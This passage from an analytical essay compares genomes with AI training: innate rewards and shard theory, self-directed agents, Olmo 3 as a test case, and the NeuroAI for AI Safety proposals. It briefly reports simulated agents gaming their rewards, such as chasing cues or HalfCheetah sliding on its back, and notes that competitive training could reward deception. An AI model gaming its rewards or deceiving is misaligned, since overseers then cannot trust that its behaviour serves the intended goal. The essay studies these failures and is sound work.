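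Another commenter pointed to signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for hunger, danger and mating long before they had large learning brains. If the newer parts of the brain learn to predict these older signals, then the thought of a dangerous person with a weapon can trigger fear without any innate circuit for weapons. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed these signals more, but saw no evidence that they give the genome reliable access to abstract concepts.

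I think neither reply refutes his narrower claim that a genome can't contain a direct link to a concept that doesn't yet exist. But both make it much harder to infer from that claim which values people can reliably end up with. A proxy that works in 99% of normal childhoods would look much like a built-in value to anyone studying only those childhoods.

### Byrnes, shard theory and the evidence from twins

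Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex. Its large-scale wiring is innate, but he thinks its detailed connections start out more or less random and come to encode a model of the world through experience. The steering part, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that respond to things like pain, warmth and taste. When a person thinks of a plan and the learning part predicts that it will lead to a rewarded sensation, the steering part rewards the plan itself. In this way a person can come to want something they have learned about, such as a favourite restaurant.

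Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, starts from a similar view. According to their main statement, quoted in Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), human values are sets of learned tendencies that become active in particular situations, and "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry" got them started. One set may become active near food and another among friends, without any single objective behind both.

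Byrnes disagrees with the word "crude". In a reply to *The heritability of human values*, he guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and that describing an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. At 40 characters a line and eight bits per character, 5,000 lines come to 1.6 million bits. That is about 0.3% of the working figure for the selected part of the human genome, which therefore has room for the circuits he proposes and for much more innate detail.

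Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He cites an analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins and 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically had negligible effects. Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable, and the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood. Miller thinks heritability should fall over that period if genes only set up a few rewards and upbringing shaped everything else.

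Heritability is a ratio:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences / total variation between people

Heritability doesn't measure how much of a trait is built in. If everyone inherited exactly the same liking for sugar, the liking would be entirely innate, but its heritability would be zero because it wouldn't vary genetically. Conversely, small inherited differences in how rewarding people find new experiences could affect their friends, travels and politics, making these heritable even if they were all learned.

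In his reply, Byrnes uses this to explain why heritability rises with age. A child may not yet have come across a way of life that suits their reward function, while an adult has met more people and ideas and had more freedom to choose among them. Pope said he would expect genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, and that shard theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. The twin data therefore rule out the theory that genes make no difference to values, but neither Pope nor Byrnes holds that theory.

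Miller also objects that evolution never needs to "scan" a finished trait to build it. If it did, he says, genomes couldn't produce spines or retinas either. This is true of selection but doesn't quite answer Turner's point. Cells build a spine in roughly the same place whatever the animal experiences, whereas the location of a learned concept depends on what the person learns. Pope compares the constraint to facts of chemistry, which limit how a cell can work without implying that cells don't work.

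Miller's position allows a lot of learning too. He cites Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's argument that a genome can leave out information that every normal environment supplies. He differs most from the others in expecting many specific adaptations, and in suspecting that the circuits behind important rewards resist outside influence because other individuals would otherwise exploit them.

The last column of this table is my reading of what would count against each view.

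| View | What is built in | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | intricate reward circuits, large-scale wiring and learning rules | people with similar reward functions drift towards similar lives | a value attached to a learned concept that no innate signal could have trained |
| Shard theory | simpler reward circuits and learning rules | values depend heavily on which situations led to reward | many separate innate circuits, each matched to one adult value |
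| Miller | many adaptations to particular problems | important values develop reliably and resist manipulation | changes in early experience that easily redirect such values to useless targets |

More standard twin studies won't show which of the three views is right, because all three are consistent with a heritability of one half. It would help more to separate an innate cue from the thing it normally indicates. Researchers could raise animals with the cue attached to the wrong object, as they have with chicks, and see whether the adults value that object or correct the mistake. They could also study people who lack a sense that a proposed cue relies on. Turner's argument about blindness is an informal version of this, but it tests only one possible mechanism.

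Byrnes and shard theory disagree mostly about how complicated the steering circuits are, so mapping those circuits in detail would address the disagreement. Finding that genes affect the structure of the cortex wouldn't address it, because Byrnes already accepts that the cortex's large-scale layout is innate.

### Agents that set their own goals

A designer can also reward a system simply for learning and let it choose what to learn about. In the simplest version, called curiosity, the reward equals the system's error in predicting what happens next. This encourages exploration, since unfamiliar places are hard to predict. However, the system may also stay in front of a television showing random static, because the static never becomes predictable.

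Learning progress avoids this by rewarding the decrease in error:

reward = earlier prediction error − current prediction error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this general kind in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later used it to let a robot dog choose between activities on a play mat. Here is how the two rewards would rank three activities, with invented errors:

| Activity | Error before practice | Error after practice | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
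|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a familiar ball | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

An agent that seeks errors watches static. One that seeks progress stacks blocks until it stops improving, and then moves on.

Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues call agents "autotelic" if they represent, generate and pursue their own goals. They define a goal as a representation of what to achieve, together with a function that tests whether the agent has achieved it. Each goal the agent sets therefore needs its own small reward function.

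Language is a convenient way to represent goals because words can be recombined. In IMAGINE, a system Colas and colleagues published in 2020, a simulated partner described what the agent had just done, such as picking up a certain object. The agent learned from these descriptions to judge whether a scene matched a sentence. It then swapped words between sentences to make new goals and practised them without further help. An agent that has heard about growing animals and picking up plants can set itself the goal of growing a plant. It can also set itself impossible goals, such as growing a lamp.

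The agent chooses its goals, but its designers still supply a great deal:

- a format for goals, such as sentences, images or positions of objects;
- a way to produce new ones, such as swapping words of the same type;
- a test of success, or the labelled experience from which the agent learns one;
- a rule for choosing between goals, such as learning progress;
- a learning algorithm, along with a body and a world in which practice leads to improvement.

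Later systems use a language model for some of these jobs. In 2023 Colas and colleagues used one to propose goals in a text-based cooking game and to judge whether the agent had reached them. This requires much less hand-written code, but the model's criteria for a worthwhile goal come from human writing.

### Learned rewards and discovered learning rules

A fixed reward function can become harmful if the world changes. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, therefore lets agents revise their rewards during life. He tested his algorithm, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), in a simplified ecosystem. Agents gave up a behaviour that was bad for them but that they had at first found rewarding, and they responded appropriately to new objects, all without anyone adjusting their rewards from outside. But a fixed rule still decides how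 the rewards change, so that rule must be built in instead of the rewards. This is an advantage if the rule stays useful for longer than any particular reward would.

Others have automated the choice of learning rule. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a program had discovered a rule for learning from reward. A neural network computed the updates for a population of agents in many environments, and an outer loop changed that network so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule did better than all existing ones on a standard set of Atari video games, and it also did well on games that were not used in the search. People had therefore been designing more of the learning machinery by hand than they needed to. But the outer loop still needed a measure of success, which the games' scores supplied.

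An agent can learn to predict its own learning progress. In 2025, Loris Gaven, Oudeyer and colleagues described MAGELLAN, a system that estimates how much a language-model agent would improve at each of a very large number of goals. It carries its estimates over between similar goals, so the agent doesn't have to practise every goal to find out which are worth practising. This makes learning progress usable with far more goals, but the designers still build in the preference for progress.

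### Signs that an evaluator is too thin

An evaluator is too thin if it leaves out something that matters to the outcome it is supposed to serve. The learner then usually pursues a cue instead of the outcome. Singh and colleagues' agents clearly did this when their reward for not being thirsty was too strong, and the HalfCheetah networks that earned reward by sliding on their backs may have done it too. People do something similar when they enjoy an artificially sweetened drink, which tastes like sugar but lacks the energy.

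An omission from the built-in reward sometimes shows only in the next generation. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), simulated agents decided when to mate and received rewards based on their energy. As they learned, they chose to mate less, so learning worked against evolution even though it did what the reward function encouraged. A designer who measured only how well the agents fed themselves would have missed the problem. Adding a reward for mating solved it.

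One can check for this by separating the cue from the outcome. One can put the taste of food where there is no food, or the food where there is no taste, and see which one the learner goes to. An agent that can learn from the outcome should lose interest in an empty cue after a while. If it never does, either the evaluator doesn't register the outcome or the reward for the cue outweighs it.

An agent that sets its own goals can keep finding new ones, but they may become trivial. After learning to put a cup 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, it might move on to 11 centimetres, then 12. Favouring goals on which the agent is making learning progress prevents some of this but not all, because an agent can make steady progress at memorizing a long fixed list of random digits, then do the same with another list. The number of goals it has reached would keep rising even if the new ones were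 trivial.

A better test is to give the agent independently chosen tasks and see whether its earlier practice helps it learn them faster than an agent that practised random goals. If it doesn't, the evaluator probably needs another preference, such as one for skills that make other skills possible. The agents that opened empty boxes passed this kind of test when the food arrived, but their reward came from a search that had already taken the food into account.

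## Checking comparisons between genomes and AI training

Comparisons between genomes and AI systems can give very different estimates of how much a learner needs at the start, because people disagree about which part of an AI system corresponds to the genome. For one open language model, the candidates range from less than a megabyte of code to about 24 terabytes of text.

### Zador's argument

Zador begins with how soon after birth animals can act. Squirrels can leap between trees within months, colts can walk within hours, and spiders can hunt from birth. Artificial networks often need far more experience. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need about four months to get that many answers. Unlabelled experience is more plentiful, but a colt taking its first steps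 has had only a few hours of it. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth, and that humans are an outlier because they spend unusually long learning.

He also explains why selection would favour this. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, the first species wins because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. The second can win if learning makes its adults better than the first's, which may happen where conditions change within a lifetime.

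An artificial network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and childhood learning. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe this training about as accurately as "supervised learning". On this view, comparing a model's training text only with the words a child hears is misleading, because the child also benefits from what evolution has put into the genome.

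Evolution has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals, but DNA can pass on at most 0.75 GB of the result to a newborn human. A language model in training can use all of its text directly. This difference helps explain why a network needs more data than a child does, but it doesn't show how much of that data a compact inheritance could replace.

Parts of the 2019 paper are now out of date. It described networks as unable to approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and expressed doubt that larger versions of the same methods would reach the intelligence of a dog or a mouse. Large language models have since done very well at language and reasoning without a brain-like design. Their success counts against Zador's prediction that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities, but not against his argument about animals.

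### Three candidates for the genome's counterpart

A good AI counterpart to the genome would pass from one generation to the next, be much smaller than the network it produces, and give that network useful abilities before the network starts learning.

Olmo 3 is a convenient test case because its developer, the nonprofit Ai2, published its training code and text as well as its weights in November 2025. The larger version has about 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 GB at two bytes each. It was trained on roughly six trillion tokens, or about 24 TB of text at four characters per token. The code figure in the table below is only illustrative. It assumes 20,000 lines of 40 characters and leaves out the software libraries the code depends on.

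| Candidate | What it passes on | Approximate size | Narrow channel? | Ability before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome, for comparison | rules for growing a body and brain | 0.75 GB, of which perhaps 61 MB is under selection | yes | innate behaviour |
| Training code and architecture | learning machinery | 0.8 MB | yes | almost none |
| Pretrained weights | learned skills and knowledge | 64 GB | no | nearly all of the earlier model's |
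| Training text | material to learn from | 24 TB | no | none by itself |

Training code is a poor match for a genome that lets a colt walk within hours, because it supplies a way of learning and a rule for scoring predictions but very little knowledge of the world. A language model with only its code and random starting weights can't complete a sentence. The code does resemble a genome in other ways. Engineers copy it from one model to the next, change parts of it and keep what works, and it is about 80,000 times smaller than the weights that training produces. Zador also regards convolution, which engineers write into the code, as the kind of constraint that evolution would supply in an animal.

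When a company adapts a pretrained model to a new job, the new model starts with nearly all of the old one's skills. But Olmo 3's weights take up about 85 times as much space as the whole human genome, and they don't have to be compressed to be passed on. Zador also points out that transfer learning typically copies all or much of a network's table of connections, while an animal's inheritance has to fit through its genome.

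The weights are innate to the adapted model, because they exist before its training begins, but the original model learned them.

The training text is the largest candidate for a counterpart to the genome, but the least like one, because a network learns from it during training much as an animal learns from its surroundings. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (a rewritten version of a 2024 preprint), group online text with libraries and archives as a store of knowledge outside the brain. Text is still an unusual environment. People also write about what they know or feel innately, such as the fear of a looming shape, so a network can learn from text some of what a human inherits.

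This system has a narrow channel between the text and the weights, whereas the genomic bottleneck lies between one generation's brain and the next. Even compressed to one bit per character, the text would take up 3 TB, about 47 times as much as the weights. The g-network in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments matches the genomic bottleneck more closely than any of the three candidates does, but the researchers designed it for that purpose, and ordinary AI training has no such component.

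### What the cell adds to the genome

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains this with an analogy to autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network with two halves. The first half, the encoder, learns to reduce an input, such as a picture of a horse, to a short list of numbers called latent variables. The second half, the decoder, learns to rebuild a similar picture from those numbers.

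In the analogy, evolution encodes the latent variables over many generations, DNA holds them, and the developing embryo decodes them. Mitchell and Cheney call the genome a generative model because, like some autoencoders, it leads to new examples of a type that vary in their details. In the variational autoencoders they have in mind, this variation comes from drawing the latent variables at random, whereas in an embryo it comes from noise in the decoding, as molecules collide and react.

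They prefer this picture to the familiar comparison with a blueprint, in which each part of the plan matches a part of the building. Many genes affect each trait, and most genetic variants affect several traits, so nobody can isolate the stretch of DNA that encodes a particular innate fear and count its bases. Selection can still change one trait fairly independently of others by favouring the right combination of variants. Similarly, some image generators can add glasses to a face without changing its apparent age.

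The analogy is less helpful for counting bits. In a trained autoencoder, the latent variables specify which horse to draw, while the decoder's weights contain most of the information about horses in general. If a cell were like the decoder, it would hold most of the information about the animal, and the size of the genome would be a poor guide to how much the animal inherits.

Mitchell and Cheney reasonably answer that the genome helps to build its own decoder. DNA specifies the proteins that read it, and as the embryo grows, each new type of cell contains a different set of proteins and uses different genes. An ordinary autoencoder's decoder, by contrast, stays the same while it generates an image.

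Besides DNA, a fertilized egg inherits proteins and chemical packaging that leaves some genes accessible and others closed. But the parents' DNA directed the making of both, so they are not entirely a separate source of information. Physics also contributes, since proteins fold, cells stick together and membranes pull tight according to laws that no gene has to describe.

The same problem came up with Kolmogorov complexity, where the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The genome's 0.75 GB works only in a cell, and Olmo 3's code works only on a computer with the right libraries installed. A fair comparison counts both the cell and the libraries, or neither. Counting only the libraries overstates how much the AI system needs built in relative to the organism, and counting only the cell does the reverse.

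*The Genomic Code* is a theoretical proposal that leaves open what the "data format" of the generative model is. It gives good reasons to doubt that inherited skills occupy separate places in the genome, but no new estimate of how many bits those skills take.

### Information from activity and surroundings

Much of a brain's wiring forms with the help of signals from its own cells. Before a young mammal opens its eyes, waves of activity cross its retinas, so neighbouring cells tend to fire together. If connections between cells that fire together grow stronger, the brain can form an orderly map of the retina without a separate instruction for each connection. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that columns of cells in the visual cortex can similarly organize themselves through simple rules that depend on use.

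Such waves add bits to the final wiring, but not all of those bits are knowledge. The exact timing of a wave is partly random and may determine which of several equally good connections forms. The general pattern, in which neighbouring points are active together, is what helps the animal see, and it comes from the way the retina develops. The closest artificial counterpart is probably the experiment by Hu and colleagues that trained a network on brackets before English. In that experiment, a short program also generated data that prepared the network to learn English.

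A predictable environment adds knowledge that the genome doesn't contain. Zador gives the example of a fruit-eating animal that inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are. The tendency is useful only because the animal's surroundings nearly always contain trees. Counting the genome's bits therefore leaves out much of what every normal adult of the species will know.

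An experimenter can separate the two sources by removing the expected input, as in the experiment with monkeys raised without seeing faces. The equivalent test for a language model is to train the same code on different text. If that code is trained only on Finnish, the resulting model will know Finnish and not English.

### Writing learned weights back, and copying them whole

In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, whatever the p-network learns in one round changes the artificial genome for the next. They describe this as a form of Lamarckian evolution and call it "biologically unrealistic", but argue that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution and compare it to the Baldwin effect.

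The end results may well be similar, but the search is much easier in the digit experiment than in natural selection. In each round of the experiment, the g-networks trained on about 120,000 target values for individual weights and biases. Natural selection has to work from how many offspring each animal leaves, which doesn't indicate which connections were wrong. The experiment shows that a compact code can represent the skill, but not that selection could find that code or how many generations it would need. Hamidi and colleagues suggest evolutionary algorithms as a next step for their own generator.

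This matters to anyone who uses these results as evidence about animals, but much less to engineers, who can use whatever works. For example, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* combines an artificial genome with gradient descent and Lamarckian inheritance to make the search faster.

AI developers can also skip compression. An animal's learned connections are lost when it dies, so its offspring inherit only what the genome and the egg contain. Developers can copy a trained network's weights in full, and each copy starts at 100% of the original's performance, compared with 98% in Zador's example. Because copying already gives a new network useful skills from the start, developers would need another reason to build a bottleneck, such as cheaper storage or better performance on new tasks.

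### Genome size and brain complexity

Animals with more complicated brains often don't have longer genomes, which suggests that genome length doesn't set the limit on innate wiring. According to Zador, the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, or about 30 GB at two bits per base.

Smaller animals vary widely too. The first two columns of numbers below come from Khan and Venkatesan, and the last follows from them.

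| Animal | Neurons | Base pairs | Base pairs per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 100 million | 331,000 |
| House fly | 100,000 | 1.5 billion | 15,000 |
| *Culex* mosquito | 226,000 | 1.38 billion | 6,100 |
| Fruit fly | 100,000 | 165 million | 1,650 |
| Honey bee | 960,000 | 250 million | 260 |

The two flies have about the same number of neurons by these rough figures, but the house fly's genome is nine times as long. The honey bee has nearly ten times as many neurons as the house fly, but its genome is one sixth as long.

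Much of the variation in genome size comes from repeated DNA. A large part of this is transposable elements, which spread by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Michael Lynch and John Conery argued in 2003 that extra DNA builds up more easily in species with small populations, where selection is too weak to remove it when it is slightly harmful. Other biologists emphasize that longer genomes are associated with larger cells and slower cell division, so a species' way of life can also affect how much DNA it carries. None of these explanations depends on how much wiring information a brain needs.

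Zador draws a different conclusion from the lungfish. He suggests that, since the human genome could have been much longer, its limited capacity may be useful as a regularizer.

But a longer genome doesn't necessarily contain more knowledge. Rands and colleagues estimate that selection protects only about 8.2% of human DNA. If more innate wiring were useful and selection could maintain it, the other 92% would have plenty of room for it. So the length of the genome probably isn't what limits innate wiring. The limit could be the rate at which selection adds and preserves information, or the poor fit between fixed wiring and a changing world. The lungfish example doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

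### Does a small genome improve generalization?

A genome that is small for some other reason might still improve generalization. Description length gives a rough way to check whether evolution needed a small genome to generalize. Under the simplest bound, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes about 69 examples per bit, or about 34 billion examples for 4.9 × 10⁸ selected bits. If each of a quadrillion animals counted as one example, evolution had about 30,000 times as many as it needed, and the genome could have held far more information without a serious risk of overfitting.

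However, animals' lives are far from independent examples. Animals in the same place face the same weather and predators, and the next ice age may be unlike anything they have experienced. The true margin could be much smaller, so this calculation weakens the case for a helpful bottleneck but does not rule one out.

Zador also points to the cortex, where the areas for vision and hearing have quite similar wiring. He suggests that the genome's limited capacity favours rules that work for many tasks. A common origin could explain the similarity just as well. Hamidi and colleagues note that evolution can duplicate a genetic program that already works and reuse it. Two copies of a circuit might then stay similar for a long time, even if separate designs would generalize better.

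In the artificial experiments, compression helped with some new tasks and not others. Large language models generalize well even though their developers copy tens of gigabytes of weights without a bottleneck, so good generalization does not require a narrow channel between generations. Such a channel may still help when a learner has to adapt from very little data.

A better experiment would keep the p-network and its training data fixed, vary the size of the g-network, and measure how quickly the resulting network learns a range of unfamiliar tasks. If the bottleneck helps, learning should be fastest at some intermediate size, because a g-network that is too small can't hold enough information and a very large one can memorize the weights.

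### The claimed link with neural scaling

Khan and Venkatesan extend the idea to the growth of brains and computers. They suggest that limits on the genome may have favoured large brains that learn from experience. They compare this to the change in chip design in the mid-2000s, when heat and power use stopped manufacturers from making single processor cores much faster and they turned to chips with several cores. They also compare it to scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computation.

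They present these only as analogies and tested none of them experimentally. They also say the available data don't establish a direct causal link between genome limits and neural complexity.

Their table of species doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it has no column for learning. They predict that animals whose genomes are small relative to their nervous systems depend more on learning, and they say the table illustrates this from the worm to the honey bee. The bee does have the least DNA per neuron and is a good learner. But the same reasoning implies that the fruit fly depends on learning more than the house fly does, and they offer no evidence on that. They also acknowledge that genome size doesn't directly measure genomic information.

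They are mistaken to present *C. elegans* as a direct illustration of the bottleneck. Its genome has ample room for a complete table of its connections, so a shortage of space can't explain any compact wiring rules it uses.

Scaling laws relate a network's performance to the number of weights it trains, and developers normally keep all of those weights. Nothing in that process corresponds to a genome that is too small to describe the network. Khan and Venkatesan also propose that built-in structure could help artificial systems when data are scarce. Experiments with artificial networks support this idea, and that support does not depend on the comparison to genomes.

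### Proposals for safer AI

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, co-written by Zador, proposes to make AI safer by imitating evolution. Agents would work through a curriculum that starts with movement and continues through predators and prey, cooperation and tool use. Each generation would pass on its skills through an artificial genome. Zador and his coauthors expect the resulting systems to balance competing goals better, share more of our basic social behaviour and make fewer "alien errors", mistakes unlike those a person would make.

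The argument about alien errors is that such mistakes are usually accidents of training, which compression would filter out. This may be true of complicated accidents, but a small genome could easily preserve simple ones. In the paper's own example, a vision system mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel because it relies on the background. The rule "sand means camel" is much shorter than a description of the animal's shape. The compression experiments behind the proposal mainly measured accuracy and reward, which don't show whether the remaining mistakes looked human.

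One argument for a curriculum is that waypoints shorten a search. Finding one path through 20 left-or-right choices can take 2²⁰ attempts, or about a million. Four waypoints divide the path into five stretches of four choices each, so 5 × 2⁴ = 80 attempts are enough. The arithmetic is correct, but the saving depends on someone knowing the waypoints or having a test that recognizes them. Waypoints also only reduce search time and don't make the target safe.

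The comparison with domestic animals has a similar gap. Dogs are good at reading human social cues, and the paper attributes this partly to brain circuits for social behaviour that dogs and people share. It suggests that AI agents could acquire compatible foundations by developing through similar stages. But dogs and people inherited much of their shared brain structure from a common ancestor, and people spent thousands of years breeding dogs to live with them. An AI agent would have only similar tasks in common with people, and those tasks include competition, which could reward deception as readily as cooperation. The paper also warns that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths.

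The paper describes sensible tests of these ideas. One would show a vision system familiar animals against unfamiliar backgrounds, another would make agents choose between a reward and avoiding a risk, and a third would compare how quickly successive generations learn. However, the paper reports only expected benefits of the platform, with no results from it. The existing experiments support the claim that a small code can hold a skill, but they provide very little evidence that an artificial genome would give an AI system safer objectives.

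### A checklist for these comparisons

1. Identify the part of the AI system that stands in for the genome. For Olmo 3, changing this choice alone can change the estimate of what is built in by a factor of 30 million.
2. Decide when the learner's own experience begins. Pretraining may be evolution in one comparison and childhood in another, but it can't be both in the same count.
3. Measure both inheritances in bits, and treat the cell and the software libraries alike.
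4. Find the narrowest point that information has to pass through, and check what makes it narrow. A limit that a designer can remove at any time is different from one that every generation faces.
5. Keep the amount of data that shaped an inheritance separate from the size of the inheritance.
6. Check how the inherited part changes. Selection, gradient descent and a programmer's edits give very different amounts of guidance.
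7. Look for a result that would have counted against the claim. If the only support is that two systems resemble each other, treat the claim as a hypothesis.
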